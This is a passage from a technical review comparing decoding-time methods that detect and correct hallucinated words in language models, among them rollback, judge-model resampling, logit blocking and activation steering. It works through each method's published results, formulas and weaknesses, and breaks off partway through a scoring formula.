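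*Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Verifier-Guided Decoding (VGD), which leaves the captioning model unchanged. For each attention head, its detector records how much attention goes from an object's name to the image and how much goes to the marker at the start of the text, which tends to receive attention not needed elsewhere. When the object is not in the picture, 455 of the model's 1,024 heads put more attention on the start marker and 569 put less, so an average over all heads is barely better than chance (AUROC 0.504). A classifier that gives each head its own positive or negative weight reaches 0.935, compared with about 0.70 for the model's confidence in its words.

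The correction is the most targeted of the four. The system uses a word list to detect an object's name as soon as the name is complete. If the score is above the threshold, the system crops the key-value cache to just before the name, blocks the name and its synonyms, and lets the model continue with the most likely remaining word. It stops after 40 rollbacks.

Yang and colleagues choose the threshold by the percentage of true objects it keeps on separate calibration images. Keeping 90% means a false alarm rate of 10%. Varying that rate produces a curve. The table shows three points on the curve and two settings of REVERSE, all for LLaVA-v1.5-7B on the same benchmark.

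| System and setting | Mentioned objects that are absent | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.8% | 51.0% |
| REVERSE, threshold 0.003 | 6.0% | 52.2% |
| REVERSE, threshold 0.0003 | 4.0% | 26.9% |
| VGD, 2% false alarms | 7.5% | 52.5% |
| VGD, 10% false alarms | 4.4% | 50.8% |
| VGD, 30% false alarms | 2.8% | 38.2% |

Up to a point, correction removes errors with almost no loss of true content. At a 10% false alarm rate, VGD removes over 40% of the error and coverage barely changes. On a second benchmark, captions at that setting stayed at about 102 words. Beyond that point, each further gain in precision comes with a substantial loss of true content. REVERSE loses almost half its coverage at its stricter setting, so it has the same problem as the truncation methods.

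The 10% setting works better for some models than for others. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the share of absent objects fell from 7.4% to 1.9%, but coverage dropped from 68.4% to 55.6%. The gains were also smaller on 4,500 images from another collection, with captions of about 12 words, where the share of captions that mention an object known to be absent fell only from 8.9% to 7.9%.

VGD depends on its detector, as DSVD does. When Yang and colleagues kept the rollback but triggered it only by the model's confidence, the share of absent objects rose from 7.8% to 8.5%. Token probability alone is enough for CoBa, perhaps because a summarizing model has the source text in its prompt, so its probabilities partly reflect what the source supports. Even there, a low probability can simply mean that many words would fit. Wu and colleagues point out that after "There is a", any one noun is unlikely, including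 the right ones.

### Rollback depth and stopping rules

The four systems go back by different distances, and each has its own way of avoiding a repeat of the same error.

| System | How far it goes back | What changes on the next attempt | When it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoBa | One token at a time, as far as necessary | The system bars the rejected tokens at that point | After 10T steps; greedy decoding takes over |
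| DSVD | 10 tokens | The model drafts five candidates, and the detector helps rank them | It makes one attempt per alarm and keeps the best draft |
| REVERSE | To the last supported phrase; after 10 failures, to the previous sentence | Higher temperature and a hint in the prompt | After 50 attempts; the text comes with a notice |
| VGD | To the start of the object's name | The system bars the name and its synonyms | After 40 rollbacks |

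A short rollback keeps more of the text but can leave the cause of the error in place, as with "I live in", while a long one discards sound words and the model may make a new mistake elsewhere. Guo and colleagues tested DSVD on SciQ with windows from 2 to 20 tokens and found that it beat greedy decoding at every size they tried. How far to roll back seems to matter less than which detector is used.

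DSVD can't get stuck in one place because it deletes 10 tokens and adds 20 after every alarm, so the text always grows. But it clears its record of scores after a revision and doesn't require the new passage as a whole to meet the 0.5 limit. If all five drafts are false, one of them still goes into the answer.

Systems that retry until something passes run the opposite risk of using up many attempts on a few cases without success. With VGD at a 10% false alarm rate, 661 of the 4,500 short captions needed a rollback, and only 13 reached the limit of 40. Those 13 would account for 520 of roughly 1,450 rollbacks, more than a third. Most corrections succeed within a try or two.

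### A synonym, a clumsy sentence, or another falsehood

A model that can't write "dog" may express the same idea by writing "puppy", so VGD also bars synonyms. Someone can list these in advance for everyday objects, but that is much harder for names, titles and dates. If the system bars the wrong year 2002, the model can still write 2001 or 2003, which a list of synonyms would not include.

Barring words can also damage the language. REVERSE doesn't do it, because Wu and colleagues found that the bars often hit harmless words such as "a" and "the" and made the text read badly. Raising the temperature avoids this problem, but the same error can return. VGD bars only object names, so it does less harm to grammar. At a 10% false alarm rate, its short captions scored 101.6 on a standard measure of similarity to human captions, against 103.9 with no correction. At 30%, the score fell to 86.4.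 False alarms are particularly harmful here because they stop the model from mentioning an object that really is in the picture, such as a dog.

Rollback fails most seriously when the model has no true alternative to offer. Wu and colleagues saw this with questions that rest on a false premise or that the image cannot answer. REVERSE often rejected every attempt and returned nothing. They treated a blank response as a sign that the question was unanswerable and ran the model again with an instruction to point out the false premise or missing information. For LLaVA-v1.5, accuracy rose from 10.7% to 26.9% on questions with too little information, but fell from 39.5% to 31.5% on answerable questions that were visually difficult. Rollback had become abstention in these cases, with the usual loss of correct answers. The method brought no clear benefit on yes-or-no questions, where the only alternative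 is the opposite answer.

DSVD always returns an answer, so its errors are harder to notice than a blank, and one of its published successes shows the danger. Asked what kind of work Joaquín Eufrasio Guzmán does, Llama-3-8B first called him a Mexican-American artist. After the rollback, it called him a Mexican politician who governed the state of Sinaloa from 2011 to 2017. This counts as a correction because the reference answer is "politician", but the real Guzmán was a general and acting president of El Salvador who died in 1875. In another example, the system correctly changed the playwright of *A Disappearing Number* to Simon McBurney, but the model then added a collaboration with "the mathematician and writer" Ruth Prawer Jhabvala, who was a novelist and screenwriter. In a third, "sterile technique" became "aseptic technique", which means nearly the same thing but matches the reference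 answer.

Ryu and colleagues object to this kind of rollback on principle. They argue that the model is badly placed to escape its own mistakes because the detector and the generator share its internal representations, and that acting after detection is too late to keep the model from going wrong. The second argument is weak when the system deletes the flagged words, since later tokens do not depend on deleted words.

 

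The point about shared representations is more serious, and Ryu and colleagues did not test it directly, since their experiments include no rollback system. The 40-entity example shows how accurate the replacements would have to be. In that example, 8.8 entities raise an alarm, and 3.2 of them are true. If the system replaces each of the 8.8 with a new entity, it has to get more than 36% of the replacements right (3.2 out of 8.8) to end up with more true entities than if it had done nothing. To match the 92% precision of simple deletion, it has to get 92% right.

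Running the detector on the replacements lowers the accuracy the model needs. The detector passes 90% of true entities and 30% of false ones, so a pass triples the odds that a replacement is true. If the system retries until a candidate passes, it breaks even when 16% of the model's new attempts are true, and it matches deletion when 80% are. This assumes the detector judges replacements as accurately as the original text. If it tends to miss the kinds of errors the model makes, the required rates are higher.

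The results on EntityQuestions suggest that success rates can be low. Guo and colleagues trained their detector on questions from the same collection, which should have favored it, but DSVD still reduced the number of wrong answers by only about 1% to 2%. The scores do not separate cases where the detector missed the error from cases where none of the five drafts contained the right answer. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on what the model has already learned, so it helps little with recent events. A better judge would help only with missed errors and badly ranked drafts, and *Monitoring Decoding* uses a second model for this purpose.

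## The case for resampling short chunks under a second model's judgement

A common way to reduce errors without a detector is to have the model answer a question several times and keep the most common answer. This works if the errors vary between attempts. But suppose the model gives a false word a probability of 95% at the point that decides the answer. If it makes eight attempts, all of them will contain that word about two-thirds of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66), and a majority vote will almost always choose it, with more attempts making that even more likely.

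Chang, Cao and Lin argue in *Monitoring Decoding* that a few critical tokens decide whether an answer is true. In their example, replacing the token "24" with "It" turns a false answer into a true one. They conclude that a system should resample only these tokens and use a better-informed model to find them, because the first model's confidence does not reveal which tokens these are.

*CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to look beyond the model's own probabilities. Let ℓ be the log probability of a token sampled from the model's distribution, and H the entropy of that distribution. Then the average of ℓ + H is exactly zero. This means that sampled tokens are on average as likely as the model's entropy predicts, whether they are true or false. A detector can still flag places where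 the model spreads its probability widely, but that won't catch a false word to which the model assigns a probability of 95%.

### How the judge scores a chunk

Monitoring Decoding runs two models together. The base model writes the answer in chunks of m tokens, with m = 3 in the experiments. A larger model from the same family, the judge, reads each chunk and computes the probability it would have given each token. With p* for the judge's probability and p for the base model's, the score of a chunk y₁ … yₘ is

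r = Σ wₛ × p*(yₛ) / p(yₛ)

The weight wₛ is one divided by the number of tokens that precede yₛ in the answer. A ratio of 1 means that both models give a token the same probability. A ratio near 0 means that the base model gave a high probability to a token to which the judge gives a very low one, as should happen with a confident error.

The system accepts the chunk if min(1, r) exceeds the threshold γ₀ × Σ wₛ, where γ₀ is a constant between 0 and 1. This rule is deterministic, although Chang and colleagues call min(1, r) a probability of acceptance. If the models agreed perfectly, r would equal Σ wₛ, so γ₀ is roughly the share of full agreement that a chunk must reach.

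The weights are meant to make early tokens count more, since later text builds on them. They have little effect, because the threshold shrinks along with the score as the answer grows. The weights matter only within a chunk, and by the twentieth token they are nearly equal.

If a chunk fails, the system deletes it, as in a short rollback, and searches for a replacement:

1. The base model proposes its N most likely next tokens.
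2. The judge's probabilities give each resulting path a score, and the system keeps the K best paths.
3. The base model extends each of these by its N most likely next tokens, and the system again keeps the K best.
4. This continues until the paths are m tokens long. The path with the highest score replaces the rejected chunk.

The main experiments used N = 2 and K = 2.

### A small search in numbers

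Suppose the base model has written "The capital of Australia is" and goes on with "Sydney, a". Count each word and punctuation mark as one token, which makes the weights 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7. The base model gave "Sydney" 60% and the judge gives it 3%, a ratio of 0.05. For the comma and "a" the ratio is 0.9. The score is therefore

r = 0.05/5 + 0.9/6 + 0.9/7 ≈ 0.29

Full agreement would have given 0.51. With γ₀ = 0.7, the threshold is 0.36 and the chunk triggers an alarm. With γ₀ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.25 and "Sydney" passes because the two harmless tokens after it raise the chunk's score. A single bad token would be even harder to detect in a longer chunk.

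The table follows the search. The percentages and the ratio refer to the newest token on each path.

| Round | Path | Base model | Judge | Ratio | Path's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sydney | 60% | 3% | 0.05 | 0.01 | Kept |
| 1 | Canberra | 25% | 95% | 3.8 | 0.76 | Kept |
| 2 | Sydney , | 50% | 45% | 0.9 | 0.16 | Dropped |
| 2 | Sydney . | 30% | 33% | 1.1 | 0.19 | Dropped |
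| 2 | Canberra . | 40% | 48% | 1.2 | 0.96 | Kept |
| 2 | Canberra , | 30% | 39% | 1.3 | 0.98 | Kept |
| 3 | Canberra . It | 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 1.10 | Dropped |
| 3 | Canberra . The | 20% | 18% | 0.9 | 1.09 | Dropped |
| 3 | Canberra , a | 35% | 28% | 0.8 | 1.09 | Dropped |
| 3 | Canberra , not | 20% | 30% | 1.5 | 1.19 | Chosen |

The base model can now finish the sentence with "Sydney". This example adds up the scores along each path. One could also read the published algorithm as scoring only the newest token, but then the low ratio for "Sydney" would have no effect, because both cities survive the first round.

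The search succeeds only because "Canberra" was the base model's second choice, since the judge cannot propose words itself. When Chang and colleagues varied N on trivia questions, accuracy rose a lot between N = 1, which returns the base model's first choice, and N = 2. It rose little beyond N = 6, because only two paths survive each round.

More worryingly, the ratio favours words to which the judge gives a higher probability than the base model does, whether or not they are true. Say the base model gives a true word 80% and a false one 10%, while the judge gives them 60% and 20%. The ratios are 0.75 and 2, so the false word scores higher although both models give the true one a higher probability. This could happen whenever another token in the chunk triggers the search. The ratio can also be low because the judge gives more probability to a different phrasing of the same thing. Ryu and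 colleagues list such a mismatch between the two models' distributions, along with the extra computation, as a weakness of methods that rely on an external model.

### Results

Chang and colleagues compared the method with greedy decoding and five other methods. Universal Self-Consistency has the model pick the most consistent of several answers, and Fine-Grained Self-Consistency has it merge what the answers have in common. Integrative Decoding applies the same idea at every token. Self-Refine has the model revise its own answer, and DoLa compares the model's earlier and later layers.

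GPT-4o graded answers to 409 TruthfulQA questions for truth and for whether they gave any information. The combined score multiplies the two grades, apparently for each answer, so it is the share of answers that are both true and informative. TriviaQA and NQ-Open ask for single facts, and GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems. Each cell shows the percentages for greedy decoding, the best rival method on that measure and Monitoring Decoding, in that order.

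| Measure | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true | 38.2 / 40.9 / 44.1 | 43.6 / 46.5 / 47.1 | 45.5 / 49.0 / 54.7 |
| TruthfulQA, informative | 98.2 / 99.2 / 98.0 | 96.5 / 97.7 / 95.3 | 93.3 / 96.5 / 96.8 |
| TruthfulQA, combined | 37.9 / 39.4 / 44.1 | 42.4 / 44.3 / 46.1 | 43.6 / 48.0 / 50.2 |
| TriviaQA | 64.8 / 66.8 / 72.1 | 72.4 / 77.0 / 80.8 | 54.0 / 56.3 / 64.6 |
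| NQ-Open | 36.6 / 38.6 / 40.5 | 39.6 / 38.7 / 47.4 | 23.0 / 28.0 / 31.0 |
| GSM8K | 24.2 / 23.7 / 27.5 | 81.4 / 80.9 / 85.2 | 60.9 / 60.9 / 79.9 |

Monitoring Decoding scored highest in every comparison except informativeness with the two Llama models. No rival beat greedy decoding on the mathematics problems. Some of Monitoring Decoding's leads are small. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3, it scored 47.1% against 46.5%, a difference of two or three questions. Its trivia gains of 7 to 11 points over greedy decoding were measured on 1,200 questions and are much harder to attribute to chance. But the trivia grading is lenient, because an answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer anywhere. "Canberra, not Sydney" would pass if the reference were "Sydney".

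The system resampled between 10% and 39% of the tokens, depending on the model and benchmark. The upper figure is more than "a few tokens". But rejecting a chunk also discards its harmless tokens, and the search may restore some of the same words, so the share of words that changed could be much lower.

### How much of the gain is borrowed knowledge

None of the five rival methods used a larger model. The judge was Llama-2-70B or Llama-3-70B for the Llama models and Gemma-2-27B for the small Gemma. It was roughly ten times the size of the model it supervised, so access to it very likely helped.

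The base model supplies only the candidates, and all the information about which tokens are wrong comes from the difference between it and the judge. If the two were the same model, every ratio would be 1 and no chunk would look suspicious. The largest gain, 19 points on mathematics, went to the smallest base model, which is consistent with the improvement coming from the judge's ability but doesn't prove it.

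Chang and colleagues do not report the obvious baseline, which is how well the judge does when it answers the questions alone. This matters in practice because anyone using the method already has to run the large model. They could instead use the same two models for speculative decoding, a standard technique in which the small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or replaces each of them. The output then follows the large model's own probabilities. If the 70B judge alone scores above 80.8% on TriviaQA, mixing in the small model's choices lowers accuracy, and the method would have to save enough computation to justify the loss.

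Giving a rival method the same judge would show whether the short chunks add anything. For example, the 70B model could rank complete answers. *Parallel Prefix Verification for Speculative Generation* (2026) has a similar step, in which the larger model reads a whole draft in one pass and returns "Correct" or "Incorrect", with instructions to choose "Incorrect" when in doubt.

It would also help to know how much a model's ability to judge facts differs from its ability to produce them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) proposes to measure this by comparing how often a model produces a correct fact with how often it correctly accepts or rejects a stated one. A model might answer "London" when asked for the capital of France and still reject the statement that London is the capital of France. If the gap is large on the model's own answers, the model can improve them without a more knowledgeable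 judge.

### A small judge, and the trouble with unfinished sentences

Work on summarization offers some evidence that a judge's skill can help even when the judge is no larger than the model it judges. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) trained a judge with 1 billion parameters to decide whether a document supports the beginning of a summary. They count a beginning as supported if it could sensibly continue into a text that the document supports. This is not a chunk method, because the judge lowers the probabilities of single candidate tokens. The table shows, for two collections of news articles, the percentage of summary sentences that a separate model judged to be supported by the source.

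| Writer | XSum, alone | XSum, with judge | CNN/Daily Mail, alone | CNN/Daily Mail, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 66.7 | 74.8 | 71.7 | 79.2 |
| 3B | 76.2 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 85.8 |
| 8B | 81.5 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 90.8 |

The judge was never larger than the writer, but it still helped an 8B model. A 3B writer with the judge slightly beat the 8B writer alone on XSum but fell short of it on CNN/Daily Mail. This comparison is missing for Monitoring Decoding.

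The same may not hold for questions answered from memory. The judge had the source document, so it needed skill at comparing texts more than knowledge of the world. Some of that skill came from a bigger model, GPT-4. The judge first trained on existing collections of complete texts, then learned to assess fragments by training on summaries in which GPT-4 had marked the errors and on others that GPT-4 had written.

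Harary and colleagues also show that fragments are hard to judge. They scored judges by F1, which balances the share of errors caught against the share of alarms that are right. On human-labeled summaries cut off at various points, a judge trained only on complete texts scored 27.5, and the version trained on fragments scored 47.6. When the fragment covered less than a third of its sentence, the scores fell to 4.9 and 27.0. A three-token chunk often contains no claim to judge, so Monitoring Decoding compares probabilities instead of relying on a verdict.

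Another solution is to draft the rest of the summary for each candidate and judge the result, as a slower alternative to CoBa did. When Harary and colleagues tried this with the 1B writer on XSum, support rose only to 70.9%, compared with 74.8% when the fragment was judged directly. They suspect that errors in the drafted ending often counted against a sound beginning.

The chunks can also be longer. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) uses whole reasoning steps of 10 to 2,048 tokens, split at paragraph breaks and at words such as "therefore" and "next". To train the judge, it labels every step before the first error as correct and the first wrong step as incorrect, and ignores the rest. This labelling suits calculations better than biographies, where it would discard many usable examples. A whole step gives the judge a complete assertion to assess, but rejecting one wastes far more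 text than rejecting three tokens.

### Token-Guard: judging without a second model

*Token-Guard*, by Zhu, Rong and Luo, also scores small pieces of text but takes most of its signals from the model that writes the answer. It checks the text at three levels.

**Tokens.** For each candidate token, the system takes the hidden state h from the model's second-to-last layer and compares it with the average h̄ over the tokens accepted so far. (For the first token it uses the average over the prompt.) The score is

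0.6 × cosine similarity(h, h̄) + 0.4 × probability of the token

and a token needs at least 0.4 to pass.

Consecutive accepted tokens form a segment. Half of the segment's score comes from its token scores, 30% from how smoothly the hidden states change between neighboring tokens, and 20% from its similarity to the prompt. The system accepts segments that score 0.75 or above and discards those that score below 0.55. For scores in between, the model rewrites the weakest token and its two neighbors, up to three times.

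**The whole answer.** The system assembles segments into candidate answers, not necessarily in their original order, and gives each a factual score f and a logical score l. The factual score includes a comparison with relevant knowledge sources, so not every signal is internal. An answer passes if

f × l / (f + l − f × l) ≥ 0.7

If the two scores are equal, each has to reach about 0.82. When both scores are below 0.5, or when two rounds of regeneration fail, the system abstains and returns "cannot answer".

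One objection to the token score is that any token passes if its cosine similarity to the preceding text exceeds two thirds, even if its probability is almost zero. That similarity mostly reflects whether a word suits the topic, and "Sydney" probably suits a sentence about Australia's capital as well as "Canberra" does.

The tests suit the method better than that example would, because most questions come with a passage that contains the answer, so closeness to the prompt is a reasonable sign of support. Zhu and colleagues measured F1, here the overlap in words between the answer and a reference answer. Averaged over seven test sets, Token-Guard raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 28.3 to 51.0, while the best rival decoding method reached 34.7. It raised Qwen3-8B's score from 44.3 to 54.0, and the best rival reached 45.8. In one example, a football report says that Frank Gore rushed for 148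 yards in the first half and scored on a 61-yard run. Asked how many yards Gore scored, the rival methods answered 148 or found too little information, while Token-Guard gave the expected 61. Both numbers were in the passage, so the model had to read it correctly but didn't have to recall anything.

Removing one part at a time shows which parts matter most. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's F1 scores on history questions from the reading test DROP and on RAGTruth, which has longer reference answers.

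| Version | DROP, history | RAGTruth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 68.5 | 43.9 | 56.2 |
| Without the special prompt | 55.2 | 32.5 | 43.9 |
| Without token scores | 47.5 | 27.1 | 37.3 |
| Without segment scores | 60.1 | 39.2 | 49.7 |
| Without whole-answer checks | 63.1 | 41.1 | 52.1 |

Token scores contribute the most, despite the objection above. The prompt, which tells the model to rely on the passage and prescribes the form of the answer, contributes more than the segment scores or the whole-answer checks. Part of its benefit may come from formatting, because answers phrased like the reference score higher on word overlap. Without the prompt, the method still averages 43.9, compared with 39.1 for the best rival on the same two sets.

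The approach is less dependable with a smaller model. With a 3B Llama, Token-Guard scored 15.7 on RAGTruth, less than half the 32.7 the same model scored with step-by-step reasoning. Zhu and colleagues attribute the low score to the long passages. They also found smaller gains on medical questions and acknowledge that the method can't make up for knowledge the model lacks.

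## The case for blocking doubtful words before they are written

Blocking keeps a false word out of the text, whereas rollback and resampling remove it after it has been written. The model gives every candidate token a probability before the decoding rule picks one, so a detector can check the most likely ones and lower the probability of any that look false. If a false word never enters the context, the model cannot build a second false claim on it, and the reader never sees it disappear from the screen.

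The detector has less information before a word is written. The classifiers behind DSVD were much better at judging an answer after the model had written it than before. A blocker also can't remove words it has already allowed. To prevent the invented place name after "I live in", it would have had to reject "in", which is not false. The judge that Harary and colleagues trained could in principle reject such a word, but it performed worst early in a sentence.

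### From a detector's score to a lower probability

A model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Subtracting *a* from one token's logit divides its probability relative to each other token's by eᵃ.

Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, used Bayes' rule to decide how much to subtract. Their model turns database records into sentences, and a separate classifier, the critic, estimates the probability that the text matches the records:

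P(word | text so far, records, match) ∝ P(match | text with the word, records) × P(word | text so far, records)

The critic scores the five likeliest words at each step. Its scores for the first few words were noisy, so its influence grows gradually over the first five tokens. In a small sample, annotators found major hallucinations in 40 of 100 ordinary texts and 30 of 100 texts written with the critic. Critics trained on the writing model's own likely alternatives did worse (37 of 100) than one trained on random wrong words, perhaps because many of the model's alternatives were not wrong.

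Harary and colleagues leave a word alone if their judge gives it at least an even chance of being supported. If that chance, p, is below 0.5, they change the logit ℓ to

ℓ + λ log(p / (1 − p))

Suppose the writing model gives a false name a probability of 60% and the true one 25%, and λ is 1. If the judge puts p at 0.1 for the false name, its weight falls by a factor of nine, to about 0.07, and the true name ranks first. The judge has little effect when p is close to 0.5. At 0.4, for example, the weight falls only to 0.40 and the false name still ranks first.

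If every word on the shortlist gets a large penalty, the system can end up choosing a word outside it that the detector never scored. Harary and colleagues prevent this by excluding all words outside the shortlist, so the system may have to pick the least doubtful of several false words.

### LettucePrevent

Beccard (2026), in *Real-time Prevention of Factual Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied blocking to answers that a model writes from supplied documents. The system, LettucePrevent, adds a check to each step of generation:

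1. It takes the k likeliest candidates for the next token.
2. A detector scores each candidate against the source document.
3. The system subtracts a large penalty from the logits of candidates that the detector considers unsupported.
4. The decoding rule chooses from the adjusted probabilities.

To save time, the system skips the check when the most likely candidate's probability exceeds a skip threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, a false word that the model gives a probability of 0.95 enters the text unchecked, so the system misses errors the model is confident about.

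To block a doubtful word before it is written, a detector must score it without using any later words. Detectors for finished text, such as LettuceDetect, read in both directions, so their score for a word can depend on the words after it. Those words don't exist yet during generation, and a detector trained on complete answers hasn't been trained on unfinished ones. Beccard trained a small detector, with 68 million parameters, whose score for a word stays the same whether the answer stops there or continues. One training pass over a finished answer of 200 tokens therefore trains it on about 200 unfinished ones.

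The labels don't fit this scheme perfectly because they come from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked unsupported passages after reading whole answers. They may have marked a word only because of what came later. Harary and colleagues cut prefixes from the same collection and left out any that ended inside a marked passage, because the right label was unclear.

Beccard tested the learned detector and a simple, untrained rule that rejects any number that does not occur in the source. The table shows the counts without and with blocking. The numbers come from 942 summaries per model, and the flagged spans come from 450 other answers.

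| Model | Invented numbers in digits, with the rule | Flagged spans, with the learned detector | Skip threshold for the learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68 → 23 (−66%) | 1,808 → 1,741 (−3.7%, not significant) | 0.99 |
| Mistral-7B | 157 → 22 (−86%) | 2,232 → 2,269 (+1.7%, not significant) | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-7B | 71 → 25 (−65%) | 2,837 → 2,082 (−26.6%) | 1.00 (never skips) |

### Why the simple rule did better

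The rule works because a string of digits either occurs in the document or doesn't. It adds less than a tenth to the running time. But some models wrote numbers as words, which the rule didn't catch. When Beccard counted those too, the reduction was between 51.9% and 64.8%. About two dozen invented numbers per model also survived as digits, which the rule should have made impossible. Beccard suspects that beam search let penalized numbers return through another version of the text.

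The count covers the same class of errors that the rule forbids, so the results show that the block works but not that the summaries became correct. In the earlier revenue example, the rule blocks the correct growth rate of 29% but would pass a summary that swapped the figures for 2021 and 2022. After "revenue grew by", the model can write only digits from the source, so it could falsely give the 2021 total of "2400" as the increase. Beccard recommends the rule for copying figures from documents, not for arithmetic.

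The learned detector has a much harder task and performs poorly at it. Its F1 on unsupported tokens was 0.39, compared with 0.36 for LettuceDetect when both classified unfinished text. Beccard reports a recall of 44%, so the detector misses more than half of the unsupported tokens. Together, the F1 and recall imply a precision of about 35%. Roughly two of every three tokens it penalizes are therefore sound, and it often forces the model away from a word it was right to choose.

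The detector helped one model and not the others. In a post on Hugging Face, Beccard attributes the difference to tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. The detector was trained on text divided by Llama 3.1's tokenizer, so it receives unfamiliar fragments from a model that splits words in different places.

One reason to doubt this is that Llama 2 doesn't use Llama 3.1's tokenizer either. Its vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, like the Mistral model's, while Llama 3.1's has about 128,000. Harary and colleagues also used their judge, built on a Llama 3.2 model, to guide OLMo models, which have a different tokenizer. The smaller OLMo model's share of supported sentences rose by 7.8 points on one news collection and 6.5 on the other. Another possible cause, shown in the table, is that Llama 2 was the only model for which the detector checked every step. But Beccard chose the thresholds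 in an earlier trial, so checking every step presumably offered no clear advantage for the other two models.

The 26.6% figure warrants some caution because LettuceDetect counted the flagged spans, and it rated Llama-2 as more prone to hallucination than Mistral, the reverse of the order in RAGTruth.

### Steering the hidden state

Instead of penalizing words, a system can try to change the internal state that produces them. In activation steering, as *GAPS* (2026) defines it, the system adds a fixed direction v to the hidden state at each step:

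h ← h + αv

The constant α sets the steering strength. A gate g(h) between 0 and 1 can multiply the added term, so that the system steers only when a detector flags a problem. If v points from typical "false" states to typical "true" ones, the detector also seems to provide the correction.

The evidence that steering can correct wrong answers is discouraging. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes on seven models with up to 7 billion parameters and steered each model along the direction its probe had found. They tried six strengths per model, and not one wrong answer became right in any of the 42 settings. Each model had well over a hundred wrong answers, so a few should have become right by chance if the steering had changed what the models said. The steering may have been too weak to change the answers, or so strong that it garbled the text. Roy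 and colleagues intervened at only one layer and one position, and they acknowledge that a better-tuned method might succeed.

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, reached a similar result on medical questions. Their probes detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86, but steering gave no reliable control across 16 combinations of models and question sets. A few hundred randomly chosen neurons carried almost as much of the signal as the most informative ones, which suggests that no small group of neurons controls the error. A probe can detect a signal that accompanies hallucinations without identifying what causes them.

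### PCNET and the detection-correction asymmetry

Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as an Anomaly*, use the term detection-correction asymmetry for a related problem: hidden states are a good place to spot errors and a bad place to fix them. Corrections that they applied at every token damaged between 26% and 90% of correct answers, depending on the model. Their system therefore uses the hidden state only for diagnosis and makes its changes in the choice of words:

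1. A small network compresses the model's last hidden state into 128 numbers, z.
2. A second network, PCNET, computes how common such a state is among factual answers. It is a probabilistic circuit, which builds a complicated probability distribution C out of simple ones by multiplying and averaging them, and so gives an exact value in one pass. The anomaly score is S = −log C(z), which is high for unusual states.
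3. The gate is β = sigmoid(S − τ), where τ is the trigger threshold. If β is below 0.05, the model continues as usual.
4. Otherwise, the system takes the eight likeliest tokens, works out the hidden state to which each would lead, and picks the token with the highest value of log P(token) − β × S(state after the token).

PCNET learns from 250 factual and 250 hallucinated answers. Training makes the factual states probable and pushes the probability of the hallucinated ones at least a fixed margin lower.

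Once the gate opens, the penalty can be very large, far larger than DSVD's. In one example, S was 7.41 for an answer that recommended antibiotics for a virus and −2.31 for the corrected answer. If two candidate tokens differed by that much and β was 0.9, the penalty would change their relative probability by a factor of about 6,000.

Nielsen and colleagues combined the gate with their own decoding rule, PC-LDCD, and with the existing corrections ITI and SADI, which steer hidden states, and DoLa, which adjusts token probabilities. The first two result columns show the share of exact answers without and with the gate. "Damaged" is the share of correct answers that the ungated correction made wrong, and "preserved" is the share of correct answers that stayed correct with the gate.

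| Correction | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Damaged, no gate | Preserved, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | 13% → 56% | 2% → 50% | 63.5% | 76.9% |
| SADI | 83% → 87% | 56% → 75% | 53.7% | 78.6% |
| DoLa | 77% → 86% | 50% → 72% | 55.3% | 77.8% |
| PC-LDCD | 80% → 87% | 49% → 72% | 53.7% | 79.3% |

The damage rate is 53.7% without the gate, though the abstract gives this as the reduced rate for the system. On a test with 150 correct answers, PC-LDCD would spoil about 81 if it acted at every token and about 31 if PCNET decided when it acted.

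Nearly all the benefit comes from the gate. Preservation rates differ by less than 3 points between methods, while each method's rate varies by about 24 points across models and runs. SADI steers hidden states and does no more damage than PC-LDCD, so the table doesn't show that changing words is safer than changing states. The TriviaQA test set has equal numbers of right and wrong answers by design, so gated ITI's score of 50% means it repaired nothing on balance, despite an apparent gain of 48 points.

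The hallucinations in PCNET's published examples look like answers borrowed from other questions, not mistakes a model would make. The "hallucinated" answer is "Paris" for Henry VIII's second wife and "Borgia" for the car company that owns Seat. Such answers are easy to recognize, which may be why PCNET's AUROC reaches 0.98 on three of the four question sets. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are plausible misconceptions, it ranges from 0.66 to 0.81. The accuracy gains have the same weakness, because replacing "Paris" with "Anne Boleyn" counts as a correction even if the model would have written "Anne Boleyn" anyway.

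Other examples show that the scoring was too harsh. One model expanded "Bechuanaland", the former name of Botswana, into a paragraph that gave the same name, and the scoring counted this as damage. In another case, the correction did cause damage by wrongly changing the county with the "Invicta" flag from Kent to Hampshire.

### A signal from the middle layers

Ryu and colleagues give another reason to act before a word appears. A model's upper layers sharply narrow its probabilities, so an error may be fixed internally before any detector can find it in the text. The researchers therefore look for a signal in the middle layers, where it is less tied to the final choice.

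Their method, DESCAPE, starts with an experiment on the model. They switch off the feed-forward parts of seven neighboring layers, which other research links to the recall of facts, and measure how far a token's probability falls:

δ = log p(token) − log p(token with those layers off)

They choose the group of layers whose removal does most harm to trivia answers that the model normally gets right, layers 12 to 18 in Llama-3.1-8B. The value of δ is near zero for words such as "the" and high for names and numbers. Among false words, extreme values are more frequent. Computing δ exactly would mean running the model twice, so a small network estimates it for each candidate. The system then scores the candidate as

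log p(token) − 0.5 × max(0, δ − 3) + bonus

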